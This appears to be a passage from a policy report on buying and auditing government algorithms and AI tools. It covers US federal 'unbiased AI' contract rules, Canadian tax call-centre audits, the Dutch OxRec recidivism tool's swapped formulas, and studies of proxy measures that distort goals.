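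England's approach is better than Ontario's at preventing a product's strength in one area from making up for a weakness in another, and it requires more documents. But Ontario gave every product the same test and had clinicians mark the results. A buyer could combine the two by making the documents compulsory and then testing each product on, say, 100 recordings that the supplier hasn't seen.

### "Unbiased" AI in American contracts

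The US government has tried to write freedom from bias into its AI contracts, though people disagree about what counts as bias far more than doctors disagree about whether a note names the right drug. An executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles". *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), memorandum M-26-04 of 11 December 2025, tells agencies how to apply the order. Vought also signed M-25-21, the memorandum on high-impact AI.

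The first principle, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires models to be nonpartisan tools that don't manipulate answers "in favor of ideological dogmas". Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

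The memorandum covers every language model an agency buys, except in national security systems, where it only encourages compliance. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report outputs that break the principles. The Department of Energy (2026) set out the rules for its own purchases in an acquisition letter that May.

Agencies must ask every supplier for an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model or its data, user guides, and a way for users to send feedback. Major developers already publish most of this material, and none of it has to include a measure of neutrality. For a riskier use, such as a chatbot for the public, an agency can also request the standing instructions that steer the model's answers, details of its content filters, and the methods and results of the supplier's own bias tests.

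The memorandum prescribes no test or pass mark, but it suggests, as an example, comparing answers to pairs of prompts on political topics. A tester might ask a model to argue for higher unemployment benefits and then for lower ones, and record whether it refuses either request. If the model refused 12 of 200 requests from one side and 4 of 200 from the other, the gap would be 4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 7.8.

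An agency could set a limit on that gap, but equal refusals are only a proxy for neutrality, since a model could accept every request and still write better arguments for one side. The two principles can also conflict. If one side's prompts contain more false claims, a truthful model will correct that side more often, and a simple count of corrections will make the model look partisan. The ban also applies to what developers do intentionally, which no test of a model's answers can reveal, because a lopsided result might come from the developer's instructions or from the model's training text.

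### What the government and its critics argue

The order's stated purpose is to ensure that models give reliable answers free of harmful ideological bias. This is reasonable, because an official who asks for a summary of the evidence on a policy needs to know if the supplier has told the model to favour one conclusion. Asking to see the model's standing instructions could reveal this. The memorandum is also fairly restrained. It advises agencies not to demand sensitive technical data, such as a model's weights, where they can avoid it, and allows for the fact that a reseller may know little about how the developer built the model. Agencies should make failure to meet the requirements grounds for ending a contract, but only if the supplier refuses to correct the problem.

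Most of the dispute has been about a standard contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages contracts that many agencies buy through. The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), appeared in March and gave diversity, equity and inclusion as examples of ideological dogmas. The law firm Baker Botts objected in *GSA's New AI Clause* that the draft gave no standard for distinguishing ideological content from a legitimate safety measure. The government might treat companies' tests for bias against demographic groups as ideology, though some state laws increasingly require such tests.

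Suppliers including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia also criticised the revised draft of GSA's AI clause over the summer (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw it.

GSA issued the final clause at the end of September 2026, and it became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), the clause mostly drops the term "unbiased AI principles", along with the ban on building in partisan judgments. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have the model prioritize accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and the model must acknowledge uncertainty. This is nearly the wording of the truth-seeking principle. The government can still run automated assessments for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content",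 and request documents and testing methods related to the principles.

*‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) collected reactions to the changes. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, welcomed them and thought they showed how unworkable the original requirement was. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing models for bias but doesn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" means. She fears that officials could use it to exclude companies whose output they dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology still sees some room for political misuse, but less than in earlier drafts. A GSA spokesperson replied that the agency had listened to comments in order to clarify definitions and obligations and reduce duplicated work for contractors.

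The critics are right about the undefined term, and the final clause is better for keeping the truth-seeking duty and dropping most of the rest. An agency can test much of truth-seeking by mixing questions that have known answers with questions nobody can answer, where the correct response is "I don't know", but it can't test for ideological content until someone defines it. There is a good reason to keep the test questions secret, since suppliers could otherwise train their models on them, but no comparable reason to withhold the definition or the limit. If GSA published both, a supplier could at least argue that it had passed.

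GSA issued the clause as a temporary departure from its regulations, and a formal rulemaking with another round of public comments will follow. The memorandum remains in force until December 2027, unless the budget office extends it.

### Terms that keep a criterion in force

The most useful parts of the GSA clause deal with model changes and have little to do with ideology. A supplier can replace the model behind a product at any time, which makes the agency's earlier test out of date. In *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, Zava (2026) recommends that private companies copy these provisions.

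| Term | What the final clause provides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Access for testing | The government can run its own automated tests on the system as its staff use it | Contractor owes only "best efforts" to provide the tools |
| Notice of worse behaviour | Within seven days of finding a material increase in bias, weaker safeguards or worse performance | The notice can come after the change |
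| Replacement models | Access to old and new versions together for 30 days (major version) or 15 (minor) | "Reasonable efforts" only |
| Suspension | The government can stop using the model at any time | The agency needs another way to do the work |
| Ending the contract | Contractor helps pay to remove the system if it is at fault | Liability capped at 25% of the affected order |

The right to test the system as staff use it is especially valuable because a model may do well on its own but badly once a contractor has added instructions, filters and a search function. The clause also overrides any conflicting terms of service, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, a summary by the law firm Wiley. But contractors can use attestations from their subcontractors as part of their proof of compliance, so the government could end up accepting a supplier's claims without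 checking them, as Ontario did.

Fifteen days is enough for a careful test if the agency has prepared. Suppose the benefits office repeats its test of 124 overpayment letters, mixed with 124 that caseworkers wrote. If two caseworkers each check all 248 at ten minutes a letter, they need about five and a half working days. An office that still has to choose the letters and write the marking guidelines would probably run out of time. The agency also needs new letters for each test.

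Many contractors don't control the model they sell. The clause gives these contractors five business days to pass on the developer's notice that it is withdrawing a model. Zava gives a current example. On 30 September 2026 Anthropic announced that it would retire one of its Claude models on 30 November, 61 days later. An agency told five business days after the announcement would have had 54 days to test the replacement and decide whether to accept it.

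Repeated tests also produce more false alarms. A tool that is 99% accurate has an 87% chance of passing the benefits office's test, which allows two faulty letters in 124. If the supplier updates the model four times a year, the same tool has a 42% chance of failing at least one of the four tests. The contract should therefore include a milder remedy than termination for a first failure. The office could keep the old version, or have caseworkers write the overpayment letters, while it checks a larger sample. If the tool fails again, the office should be free to end the contract.

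An agency may have to pay part of the cost of removing a tool. If the order was worth $400,000 and removal costs $250,000, the cap limits the contractor's share to $100,000 and the agency pays the other $150,000. Contractors want a cap because unlimited liability could exceed everything they earn from the contract. But an agency may keep a tool that has failed its test to avoid that bill, so it should estimate the cost of removal before it signs. It should also keep enough trained caseworkers to write the letters without the tool, so that it can use its right to suspend the system at any time.

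## What audits find after launch

A right to keep testing a system helps the public only if someone uses that right. National audit offices and inspectorates sometimes test systems themselves, often years after launch. They can see staff records, source code and old targets, so they can compare a service with its original goal.

Auditors have found that a service can fail after approval in several ways. The agency may lower its standard or reward staff for something other than the goal. The system's data may become outdated, or staff may use the system on people unlike those in the original test. Sometimes the system never did what officials approved, and nobody noticed.

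The first two are forms of goal drift, in which the standard a service is held to in practice moves away over time from the goal it was approved for. Goal drift is this report's term, not the auditors'.

| What goes wrong | Example | A check that can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The agency lowers the standard | Canada's tax agency moved its phone target from 2 minutes to 15 | Compare the current standard with the original |
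| The agency rewards something else | Accuracy made up less than 9% of a phone agent's evaluation | Compare the evaluation form with the goal |
| The population or data no longer fits | A Dutch probation tool relied on data about Swedish prisoners | Retest on recent local cases |
| The system never did what officials approved | The same tool ran with two formulas swapped | Recalculate known cases independently |

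### A phone standard that changed

Canada's Taxpayer Bill of Rights promises people complete, accurate, clear and timely information. On the Canada Revenue Agency's phone lines, the service standard for "timely" used to require agents to answer 80% of calls within 2 minutes. From the 2019–20 financial year, it was 65% within 15 minutes, although the right hadn't changed. The Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025) shows how the agency performed against the lower standard.

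| Financial year | Agents | Calls answered within 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–20 | 3,517 | 43% |
| 2020–21 | 5,323 | 33% |
| 2021–22 | 7,186 | 54% |
| 2022–23 | 7,782 | 70% |
| 2023–24 | 5,837 | 49% |
| 2024–25 | 4,547 | 18% |

The agency met the standard only in 2022–23, when it had more than twice as many agents as in 2019–20. Two years later, it had 42% fewer agents than at that peak, and people who chose to speak to one waited about 31 minutes on average. In June 2025, only 5% of calls met the standard. But the agency also did worse in 2020–21 than the year before, despite having about 1,800 more agents, so staffing doesn't fully explain the results.

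Lowering a standard can be reasonable, because staff learn little from a target they can't reach and callers may prefer a realistic promise. But the new standard lets 35% of callers wait more than 15 minutes and sets no maximum wait. An agency that changes a standard should explain why and keep publishing results against the old one, so that people don't mistake a rise in "on time" calls caused by the easier standard for better service.

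The old standard was also easier to meet than it looked. An earlier audit by the Auditor General, in 2017, found that the agency had blocked more than half of its calls in a year, about 29 million of 53.5 million. Those callers never joined the queue, so they didn't lengthen the reported waits. Suppose 100 people call, and the agency blocks 54 of them and answers 80% of the other 46 within two minutes. It meets its standard, but only about 37 of the 100 callers get a prompt answer. To prevent this, an agency has to count everyone who tried to call.

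### What the agency rewarded

The Auditor General of Canada found that accuracy made up less than 9% of a phone agent's evaluation score. Schedule adherence, or being available for calls at the planned times, counted for far more. If the parts of the score add up, an agent who got every answer wrong could still score over 91%. Similarly, an AI scribe with no points for accuracy could have passed Ontario's procurement test.

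Rewarding punctuality makes some sense, because callers can't get any answer if nobody is at the phone. Punctuality is also much easier to measure than accuracy. The phone system records when an agent is available, but someone who knows tax law has to listen to a call to judge the answer. The agency could keep the schedule score but set a minimum score for accuracy that good attendance can't offset.

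The audit doesn't show that the evaluation scores caused the wrong answers. Tax rules are complicated, and agents may lack training or good reference material. The agency has eight contact centres, so it could give accuracy more weight in the scores at a few of them first and see whether answers improve there.

### 17% or 92%?

Between February and May 2025 the auditors placed 167 calls with general questions. The agents answered questions about individual taxes accurately only 17% of the time. They did better on benefits (56%) and business taxes (54%), but only about a third of those answers were complete. An average call about individual taxes took 52 minutes, including the wait, so the auditors spent about five hours on the phone for each accurate answer on that topic.

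The Canada Revenue Agency gave a very different figure in its November 2025 statement, *Contact centre accuracy and service representatives training*. The agency reviews more than 100,000 recordings a year through its monitoring programme and found that agents gave accurate information 92% of the time. It pointed out that the 17% came from only 50 calls. With a sample that small, the true figure could plausibly be from about 8% to 30%, which is still very low.

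The two figures describe different calls. About 80% of the agency's calls concern the caller's own account, and an agent can often read the answer from a screen. The auditors' 17% covers only general questions, which depend more on the caller's circumstances and on changing rules. The agency says the auditors also reviewed calls about personal accounts and found the answers highly accurate. An agent could therefore answer most account questions correctly while getting most general ones wrong.

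But the mix of calls can't explain the whole gap. Suppose 80 of every 100 calls are about accounts and agents answer all of them correctly. If they answer 17% of the other 20, the general questions, correctly, overall accuracy is about 83%. If they did as well on all the general questions as they did on benefits, overall accuracy would still be only about 91%. For the agency to reach 92%, its recordings must have included fewer or easier general questions, or its reviewers must have accepted answers that the auditors would have marked wrong.

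With 100,000 calls, the margin of error from chance alone is about 0.2 percentage points, but a large sample would not correct for reviewers who score too leniently. If the agency still has the recordings of the auditors' 167 calls, it could have its own reviewers score them without seeing the auditors' verdicts. It could also publish its accuracy for general and account questions separately, because the 92% figure is of little use to someone calling to ask whether they can claim a deduction.

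### Six questions for a chatbot

The agency's chatbot, Charlie, answered two of the auditors' six questions correctly. Six questions are very few, and a system that exactly met the agency's internal threshold of 70% accuracy could do this badly by chance.

If each answer has a 70% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance of each poor result is:

- none right: 0.3^6, or about 0.1%
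- one right: 6 × 0.7 × 0.3^5, or about 1.0%
- two right: 15 × 0.7^2 × 0.3^4, or about 6.0%

If Charlie's true accuracy were 70%, it would get two or fewer of six questions right about 7% of the time. The auditors' result of two correct answers out of six is therefore a reason to suspect that Charlie fell short of 70%, but it isn't strong evidence. The 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 4% to 78%. If Charlie had answered 20 of 60 questions correctly, the interval would have been about 22% to 47%, which is too far below 70% for the agency to blame bad luck.

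The test is much stronger evidence that Charlie would miss a higher standard. A chatbot that was 90% accurate would get two or fewer of six questions right in only about one of every 800 such tests. Whether Charlie "failed" depends on what accuracy the agency should have required. A 70% threshold would allow three wrong answers in ten, even though the agency's callers have a right to accurate information. AI Answers, the Canada.ca service, scored 96.7% in its third trial, but with different questions and judges.

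A newer version of the agency's chatbot was about 90% accurate in tests before release. The six questions to Charlie aren't evidence for or against that figure, because the newer version is a different system. The agency now recommends a generative AI chatbot, still labelled a beta, to people who want to avoid the phone queue. If many callers take that advice, the questions left for phone agents will change, and both services will need new tests.

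### How OxRec works

The Dutch probation service has had the other two problems, old data from a different population and a system that never worked as intended. Its staff, who work for three organisations, advise prosecutors and judges about suspects and offenders, and may recommend, for example, treatment or an order to stay away from a particular place.

The Dutch probation services have used OxRec, the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool, since 2018 to estimate the chance that someone will reoffend within one or two years. Staff have to complete it for everyone they advise on. They completed it more than 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024, according to *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, a February 2026 report by the Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid).

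The Dutch version uses 13 characteristics, such as age, education, income and drug misuse. Each raises or lowers a score, and a formula turns the total into a percentage. For example, drug misuse adds 0.4117 in the estimate for violent offences. In this type of model, that multiplies a person's estimated rate of reoffending by about 1.5 (e^0.4117). For any kind of offence, a two-year chance below 30% is "low", 30% to 50% is "medium" and anything higher is "high".

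The percentage and the category automatically go into the probation officer's report, which may reach a judge. The inspectorate found 97 published court decisions that mention OxRec, but courts publish only some of their decisions.

### The swapped formulas

OxRec has one formula for prisoners and another for everyone else. The inspectorate read the source code and found that the programmers had swapped the two formulas. The software therefore overestimated the risk of reoffending for non-prisoners and underestimated it for prisoners. Records of earlier versions showed that the mistake dated from the launch in 2018.

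The software had two other faults. It treated people who had spent less than six months in prison as if they hadn't been in prison. For them, this mistake cancelled out the swap, so they got the right formula. The software also used 0.512 instead of 0.571 as the value for drug misuse when it predicted any kind of reoffending, which made the estimated rate for people who misuse drugs about 6% too low.

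Anyone could have checked the calculation, because the developers had published the formula and its values. A tester could have invented ten people, used the formula to work out their scores, and compared these with the software's scores. If the ten had included someone serving a long sentence and someone who had never been in prison, the test would almost certainly have revealed the swap in an afternoon.

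Before launch, the probation service commissioned a study of how well OxRec predicted reoffending among 15,401 Dutch people. The developers ran the study with the correct formulas, so its results describe a version of OxRec that probation officers never used.

### How often was the risk category wrong?

To measure the effect of the faults, the inspectorate generated every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million. It calculated the risk for each twice, once as the developers intended and once as the probation service's software did.

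| Risk category | Any offence | Violent offence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

In the simulation, the category for reoffending in general was wrong for about 21% of combinations of answers. Press accounts gave the figure as 20%. A news release, Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering* (2026), wrongly described it as about a quarter of the probation service's recommendations. A quarter is more than 21%, and the simulation covered combinations of answers, not recommendations about real people.

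The simulation gives a very rare combination the same weight as a common one, so multiplying 21% by 43,500 does not reliably estimate how many people were put in the wrong category each year. The real number could be much lower or higher than the result of about 9,000.

It is also uncertain whether OxRec mostly underestimated or overestimated risk. In the simulation, it underestimated the risk of reoffending in 75% of combinations, by an average of 4.9 percentage points. But three of the form's four options for time in prison are six months or longer, so most of the simulated people had served long sentences, and the swap lowered their estimated risk. Real clients include many suspects and others who have never been in prison, and the swap raised their estimated risk. The inspectorate expects that a correct tool would usually have given a higher category, but this may not be true of the people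 the probation service assessed.

The comparison also covers more than programming mistakes. The original OxRec used migration background and severe mental illness, and the Dutch version leaves both out. The inspectorate counted the effect of leaving them out as part of the error. Yet the probation service dropped migration background because using it would have been direct discrimination. Some of the 21% therefore comes from leaving out a factor that the service could not lawfully have used.

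If the probation service still has the answers its staff entered, a better way to find the true number is to run them through the corrected software and count how many categories change. The service could do this separately for suspects, prisoners and people serving sentences outside prison, starting with the cases where a court relied on the result.

### Old data from another country

Even with corrected formulas, OxRec would still be used for groups that its original data did not cover. Its developers built it in 2016 from records of 37,100 people who were in Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009. Dutch probation officers use it for people in prison, people with other sentences, and suspects who have not been convicted.

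The Dutch study before the launch showed that OxRec greatly overestimated how many people would reoffend, so the developers lowered everyone's estimates by the same factor to match the Dutch average. They did not recalculate the weight of each characteristic. If unemployment, for example, was a stronger warning sign in Sweden than in the Netherlands, the Dutch version still used the Swedish weight.

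The study also measured how well the tool ranks people, using the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who didn't. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. OxRec scored 0.75 in Sweden and 0.68 in the Netherlands, so it ranked the wrong person higher in about a third of Dutch pairs.

One possible reason is that the same words had different meanings. In the Swedish data, someone had a job if they did at least four hours of paid work a month. Dutch officers also counted volunteering and caring for one's children. Definitions differed for 11 of the 13 characteristics.

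The Dutch version introduced further errors through the way it left out two characteristics. It treats everyone as free of severe mental illness, so it underestimates the risk of people with psychosis. It also gives everyone 30.75% of the points for a migration background, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners had one. Such averaging can work for population estimates, but it isn't suitable for individuals. According to the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, the developers should have retrained the model without those characteristics, which would have adjusted all the other weights.

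The probation service had been collecting suitable Dutch data since 2018 but didn't use it to retrain or recheck the tool. A recheck would have been a second chance to discover the swapped formulas, but only if someone had looked at prisoners separately. Suppose 40% of prisoners and 30% of an equally large group of other clients reoffend, but the swapped formulas predict 30% for prisoners and 40% for the others. The average prediction across both groups would match the actual rate of 35%, even though the prediction for each group was off by 10 percentage points.

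Two of the remaining characteristics, neighbourhood and income, may also disadvantage people with a migration background. Gijs van Dijck, a law professor, warned about the neighbourhood score in 2020. The probation service replied that it didn't ask about ethnicity and that the score changed the estimates by only 0 to 2% on average. But a characteristic that may discriminate is hard to justify if it barely improves the predictions. The inspectorate considers it unlawful to use either characteristic without much stronger evidence that the tool needs it.

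### Why nobody noticed for seven years

Probation officers were supposed to be the safeguard, because they assessed each person themselves and could disagree with OxRec if they gave reasons. In 2023 and 2024, their final judgement matched OxRec's result in 78% of cases, but nobody knows how often they would have reached the same judgement without it.

Officers had good reasons to follow the tool. A training podcast compared the reliability of their judgement to a coin toss. The software showed them OxRec's result and then immediately prompted them for their conclusion. Some of the five officers the inspectorate interviewed said OxRec counted as much as their own view, or could decide a doubtful case. Others said they still had to justify their conclusion in full and were free to depart from the tool.

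They also had little chance of learning that it was wrong. Officers often don't find out whether someone they assessed has reoffended. When they do, a single case proves nothing, because a person with a 30% risk might or might not reoffend. Only someone who compared predictions with results for hundreds of people could have seen the pattern, and no one in the three organisations had that job.

The probation service makes a reasonable case for using such a tool to reduce reliance on an officer's gut feeling. It cites research suggesting that structured tools combined with professional judgement work better than judgement alone, but that research concerns tools that work as designed. The service also uses three other tools to assess men suspected or convicted of sexual offences. The inspectorate found no programming mistakes in those, but two have never been validated on a Dutch population.

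### The pause

The inspectorate told the service's directors about its first findings in July 2025. The service stopped using OxRec on 12 February 2026, the day the report came out. At the usual rate, officers would have used the tool about 25,000 times in those seven months. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beslisnota beleidsreactie rapport Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), a briefing note for the responsible minister, explains that the pause affected many officers' daily work and needed careful preparation. The directors had begun work on corrections to the software, but it isn't clear whether these took effect before the pause.

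Officers now assess the risk of reoffending without OxRec, and a colleague may check their work instead. Working without the tool avoids its errors but may bring back the inconsistency it was meant to reduce. Nobody has published a comparison of the two methods.

In reply to written questions from a member of the lower house, the Dutch government said it knows of no case in which a court wrongly gave someone a heavier sentence because of an algorithm's estimate (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21)*, 2026). This is only mildly reassuring, because the inspectorate did not examine how OxRec's results affected advice or sentences.

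The probation service wants to use OxRec again once it has made all the improvements, and the government promised parliament an update in autumn 2026. There seems to have been no announcement of OxRec's return by early December. The Algorithm Register's *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*, last changed four days after the pause began, lists the tool as "in development". An Algorithm Register entry from December 2025 still lists it as in use, which will mislead readers who find only that entry.

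There is also a dispute about whether OxRec is AI. The inspectorate considers it a high-risk AI system that must meet most of the EU AI Act's requirements from August 2030. The probation service had concluded that the Act didn't apply because OxRec doesn't keep learning as staff use it. *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?* (Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues, 2026) uses OxRec to examine where traditional statistics ends and AI begins. The classification determines which legal duties apply, but a swapped formula does the same damage either way, so an agency that tests only the systems it calls AI will miss such faults in its other systems.

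### How the Netherlands Court of Audit tests algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit checks how the national government spends money and carries out policy. Its 2021 report *Understanding Algorithms* sets out a general method for examining algorithms. Auditors look at four areas and consider ethical questions, such as fairness, within each.

| Area | What auditors want to know | What the inspectorate found at the probation service |
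|---|---|---|
| Governance and accountability | Who is responsible, and for what goal? | No one person or body was responsible |
| Model and data | Does the model suit its purpose, and does anyone check its quality? | Old Swedish data and no regular checks |
| Privacy | Does the use of personal data follow the law? | No data protection assessment of the risk tools |
| IT controls | Who can change the software, and how do they test changes? | Too few software tests to catch the faults |

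The last column applies the Court of Audit's framework to the inspectorate's findings. The Court did not examine OxRec itself. The comparison suggests that the Court's questions would have revealed serious weaknesses, even if auditors might not have found the swapped formulas.

In 2022 the Court used the framework on nine government algorithms, and only three met all the basic requirements. The police, for instance, used an algorithm to predict where and when crime was likely but didn't check it for bias. The agency responsible for identity documents could not tell for itself whether an algorithm that assesses passport photos worked properly, because an outside company had developed and managed it. Ontario's auditor found the same weakness in the province's online identity check.

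The auditors chose algorithms that affect people or businesses rather than drawing them at random, so the share that passed, three out of nine, isn't an estimate for the whole Dutch government. The six that failed may still have given correct answers, since an algorithm can be accurate without meeting the requirements if its developers were careful or lucky. An algorithm that passes because its agency has good procedures can still make mistakes that those procedures don't catch.

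Auditors using the Court's framework mostly check whether an organisation has the right safeguards, which lets them compare very different systems, from pension payments to policing. The inspectorate's work on OxRec differed mainly in that it also recalculated the results. This takes longer and requires access to the code, but of the two methods, only recalculation can be expected to find a swapped formula. A sensible audit programme would use the framework to identify the weakest systems and then recalculate a sample of their results.

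In 2024 the Court followed up with a wider but shallower survey of 70 government organisations, which reported 433 AI systems. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of these systems, and only 5% of the 433 were in the public algorithm register. For 35% of the systems already in use, the organisations did not know whether the system was performing as expected.

That last figure is the most worrying, because an agency can't notice that a system has drifted from its goal if it doesn't know how well the system works now. The organisations all supplied their own answers, though, and the answers depend on what each one considers AI. Under the probation service's definition, OxRec would not have been listed.

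### An Australian audit

In *Governance of Artificial Intelligence at the Australian Taxation Office* (2025), the Australian National Audit Office compared the tax office's practice with the tax office's own stated principles for using data ethically. In May 2024 the tax office had 43 AI models in use, and 74% of them, or about 32, had no completed data ethics assessment. The auditors judged the tax office's arrangements for AI to be only partly effective.

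The audit is good evidence that the tax office wasn't keeping its own promises, but it doesn't show how many taxpayers the models treated wrongly. The auditors examined how the office managed its models, not how often each one was right. To measure that, they would have needed to test the models on cases with known answers, much as their Canadian counterparts did by phone.

### What to keep for the auditor

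Auditors can do this work only if an agency has kept the right records. The Dutch inspectorate could date the swapped formulas to 2018 because the probation service had saved earlier versions of its software. This is harder for a system that runs on a supplier's language model, because the supplier may retire the model, and then nobody can rerun old cases on it.

The invented benefits office could prepare for an audit by saving each applicant's letter, the tool's draft, the reply the caseworker sent, and the version of the model and its instructions. It should also keep the original acceptance criterion, with the date and reason for every change. These files contain personal data, so the office would need a legal basis, a time limit and strict limits on who can read them. Keeping only the random sample it draws each month for monitoring would put fewer people's details at risk. But if an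 audit later found a fault like OxRec's, a sample would only let the office estimate how many applicants it had misinformed. It would need the full records to find and write to each of them.

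## What is lost when a measure stands in for the goal

A system can work exactly as its designers intended, pass its test, and still fail the public if the test relies on a proxy for the goal. This failure is harder to notice than a mistake such as a swapped formula, which an auditor can find by recalculating the results.

### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, Charles Goodhart, an economist then at the Bank of England, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the idea its popular form, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. At about the same time as Goodhart, the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued more broadly that the more officials rely on a number for their decisions, the more people will corrupt it and the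 more it will distort the work it is supposed to monitor. Campbell's law therefore predicts that the service itself will get worse, in addition to the loss of information that Goodhart described.

Both are rules of thumb, and neither explains why a measure diverges from a goal. This can happen by chance, because people shift their effort to whatever is measured, or because a system predicts the wrong quantity.

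### High scores are partly luck

Suppose many suppliers offer the invented benefits office a letter-drafting tool. Each tool's test score is its true accuracy plus an error that depends on which letters happened to be in the sample. If the error is independent of the true accuracy, the office should expect:

true lead over the average = lead in the score × V / (V + E)

V is the variance of true accuracy among the tools, and E is the variance of the error. If the two are equal, the fraction is one half, so tools that score 4 points above the mean are, on average, only 2 points above the mean on the goal. This is exact if true accuracy and the error are both normally distributed, and a reasonable approximation in many other cases.

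These numbers are realistic. With 225 letters and accuracy of around 90%, the error in a tool's score has a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. If the tools' true accuracies also have a standard deviation of 2 points around an average of 90%, a tool that scores 94% is probably about 92% accurate, since only half of its lead over the average is expected to reflect true accuracy. With 900 letters, the error's standard deviation falls to 1 point, that fraction rises to 4/5, and the best estimate for the same score is 93.2%.

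The highest score can overstate a tool's accuracy even when nobody cheats, because the tool may have won partly by luck on the test letters. It is still the best choice on this evidence, but if a business case assumes 94% accuracy, the tool will probably fall short. The office can get a fairer estimate by testing the winner again on new letters that played no part in its selection.

### Effort moves to what counts

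*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) models an employee who divides effort between tasks. Suppose a caseworker can work on speed or on care, and finds an hour of either equally tiring. If speed earns a bonus and care earns nothing, the caseworker will put all the effort into speed. To get both, the employer must pay the same for an extra hour of each, which is impossible if nobody can measure care. A fixed salary may then be the best contract. It works in the model because people will do some work without a bonus and don't mind how they divide it.

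Real caseworkers often care about accuracy for its own sake, so the shift is usually partial. But the same incentive applies to the Canadian tax agents whose evaluations barely counted accuracy, and to staff who have to meet a target for using an AI assistant.

English ambulance services provide some of the best evidence. In the early 2000s the government wanted them to reach 75% of immediately life-threatening emergencies within 8 minutes. It published star ratings, and managers of services that did badly could lose their jobs. Reported response times improved sharply. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) examined how much of that improvement was real.

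If crews simply drove as fast as they could, the number of responses should fall smoothly with each extra minute of response time. Some services instead had a spike just under 8 minutes and a sudden drop just above it. Inspectors found that about a third of services had "corrected" response times to bring them under the limit. Services also started the clock at different moments, and the share of emergency calls they classed as life-threatening ranged from less than 10% to more than 50%.

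Some patients probably did get help sooner, but the figures can't show how many. The target also treated an ambulance that took 9 minutes the same as one that took 40, so once a service had missed the limit, hurrying no longer improved its score. And since a quarter of calls could take longer than the limit, a service could meet the target while neglecting remote villages.

### Health costs and health needs

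A computer model has no fatigue or personal incentives, but its developers can still aim it at the wrong goal by training it to predict a poor proxy. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) made this problem widely known by examining an American model that chose patients for extra care by their predicted costs.

The model predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, so an accuracy test would not have revealed a problem. But at the score that automatically qualified patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of illnesses, so the model rated them as healthier than they were. The researchers worked with the manufacturer on a version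 that predicted a combination of health and cost, which reduced this bias by 84%.

### Whose tax returns to check

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax agency, faced a similar choice when it selected tax returns to audit. These audits each check one taxpayer's return, unlike the audits of whole agencies in the previous section. Many concern the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which tops up the income of low-paid workers, especially those with children. The IRS typically freezes the refund until the audit ends.

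*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) studied about 148 million returns and 780,000 audits, mainly for the 2014 tax year. The IRS doesn't record race, so the researchers used names and neighbourhoods to estimate the probability that each taxpayer was Black. They found that the agency audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. The two figures come from different ways of using the probabilities, and the true figure should lie between them. The researchers checked this against records in which people had stated their own race.

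Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the credit, and claimants face more audits, but that explains only part of the gap. Among claimants alone, the lower estimate was still 3.00% for Black taxpayers and 1.04% for others.

To find the cause, the researchers needed returns with known errors, including returns nobody had suspected. The IRS audits a random sample of returns almost line by line for research. The researchers used these audits to train their own models and simulate which claimants the agency would select under different objectives, keeping the overall audit rate for claimants at 1.45%.

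| Basis for selection | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| True overclaimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Predicted underreported tax of all kinds | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| True underreported tax of all kinds | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Changing what the model predicts reverses the gap. Based on the rates, about a fifth of claimants are Black. Black claimants received about 43% of the audits, but would have received about 6% if the model had predicted all underreported tax.

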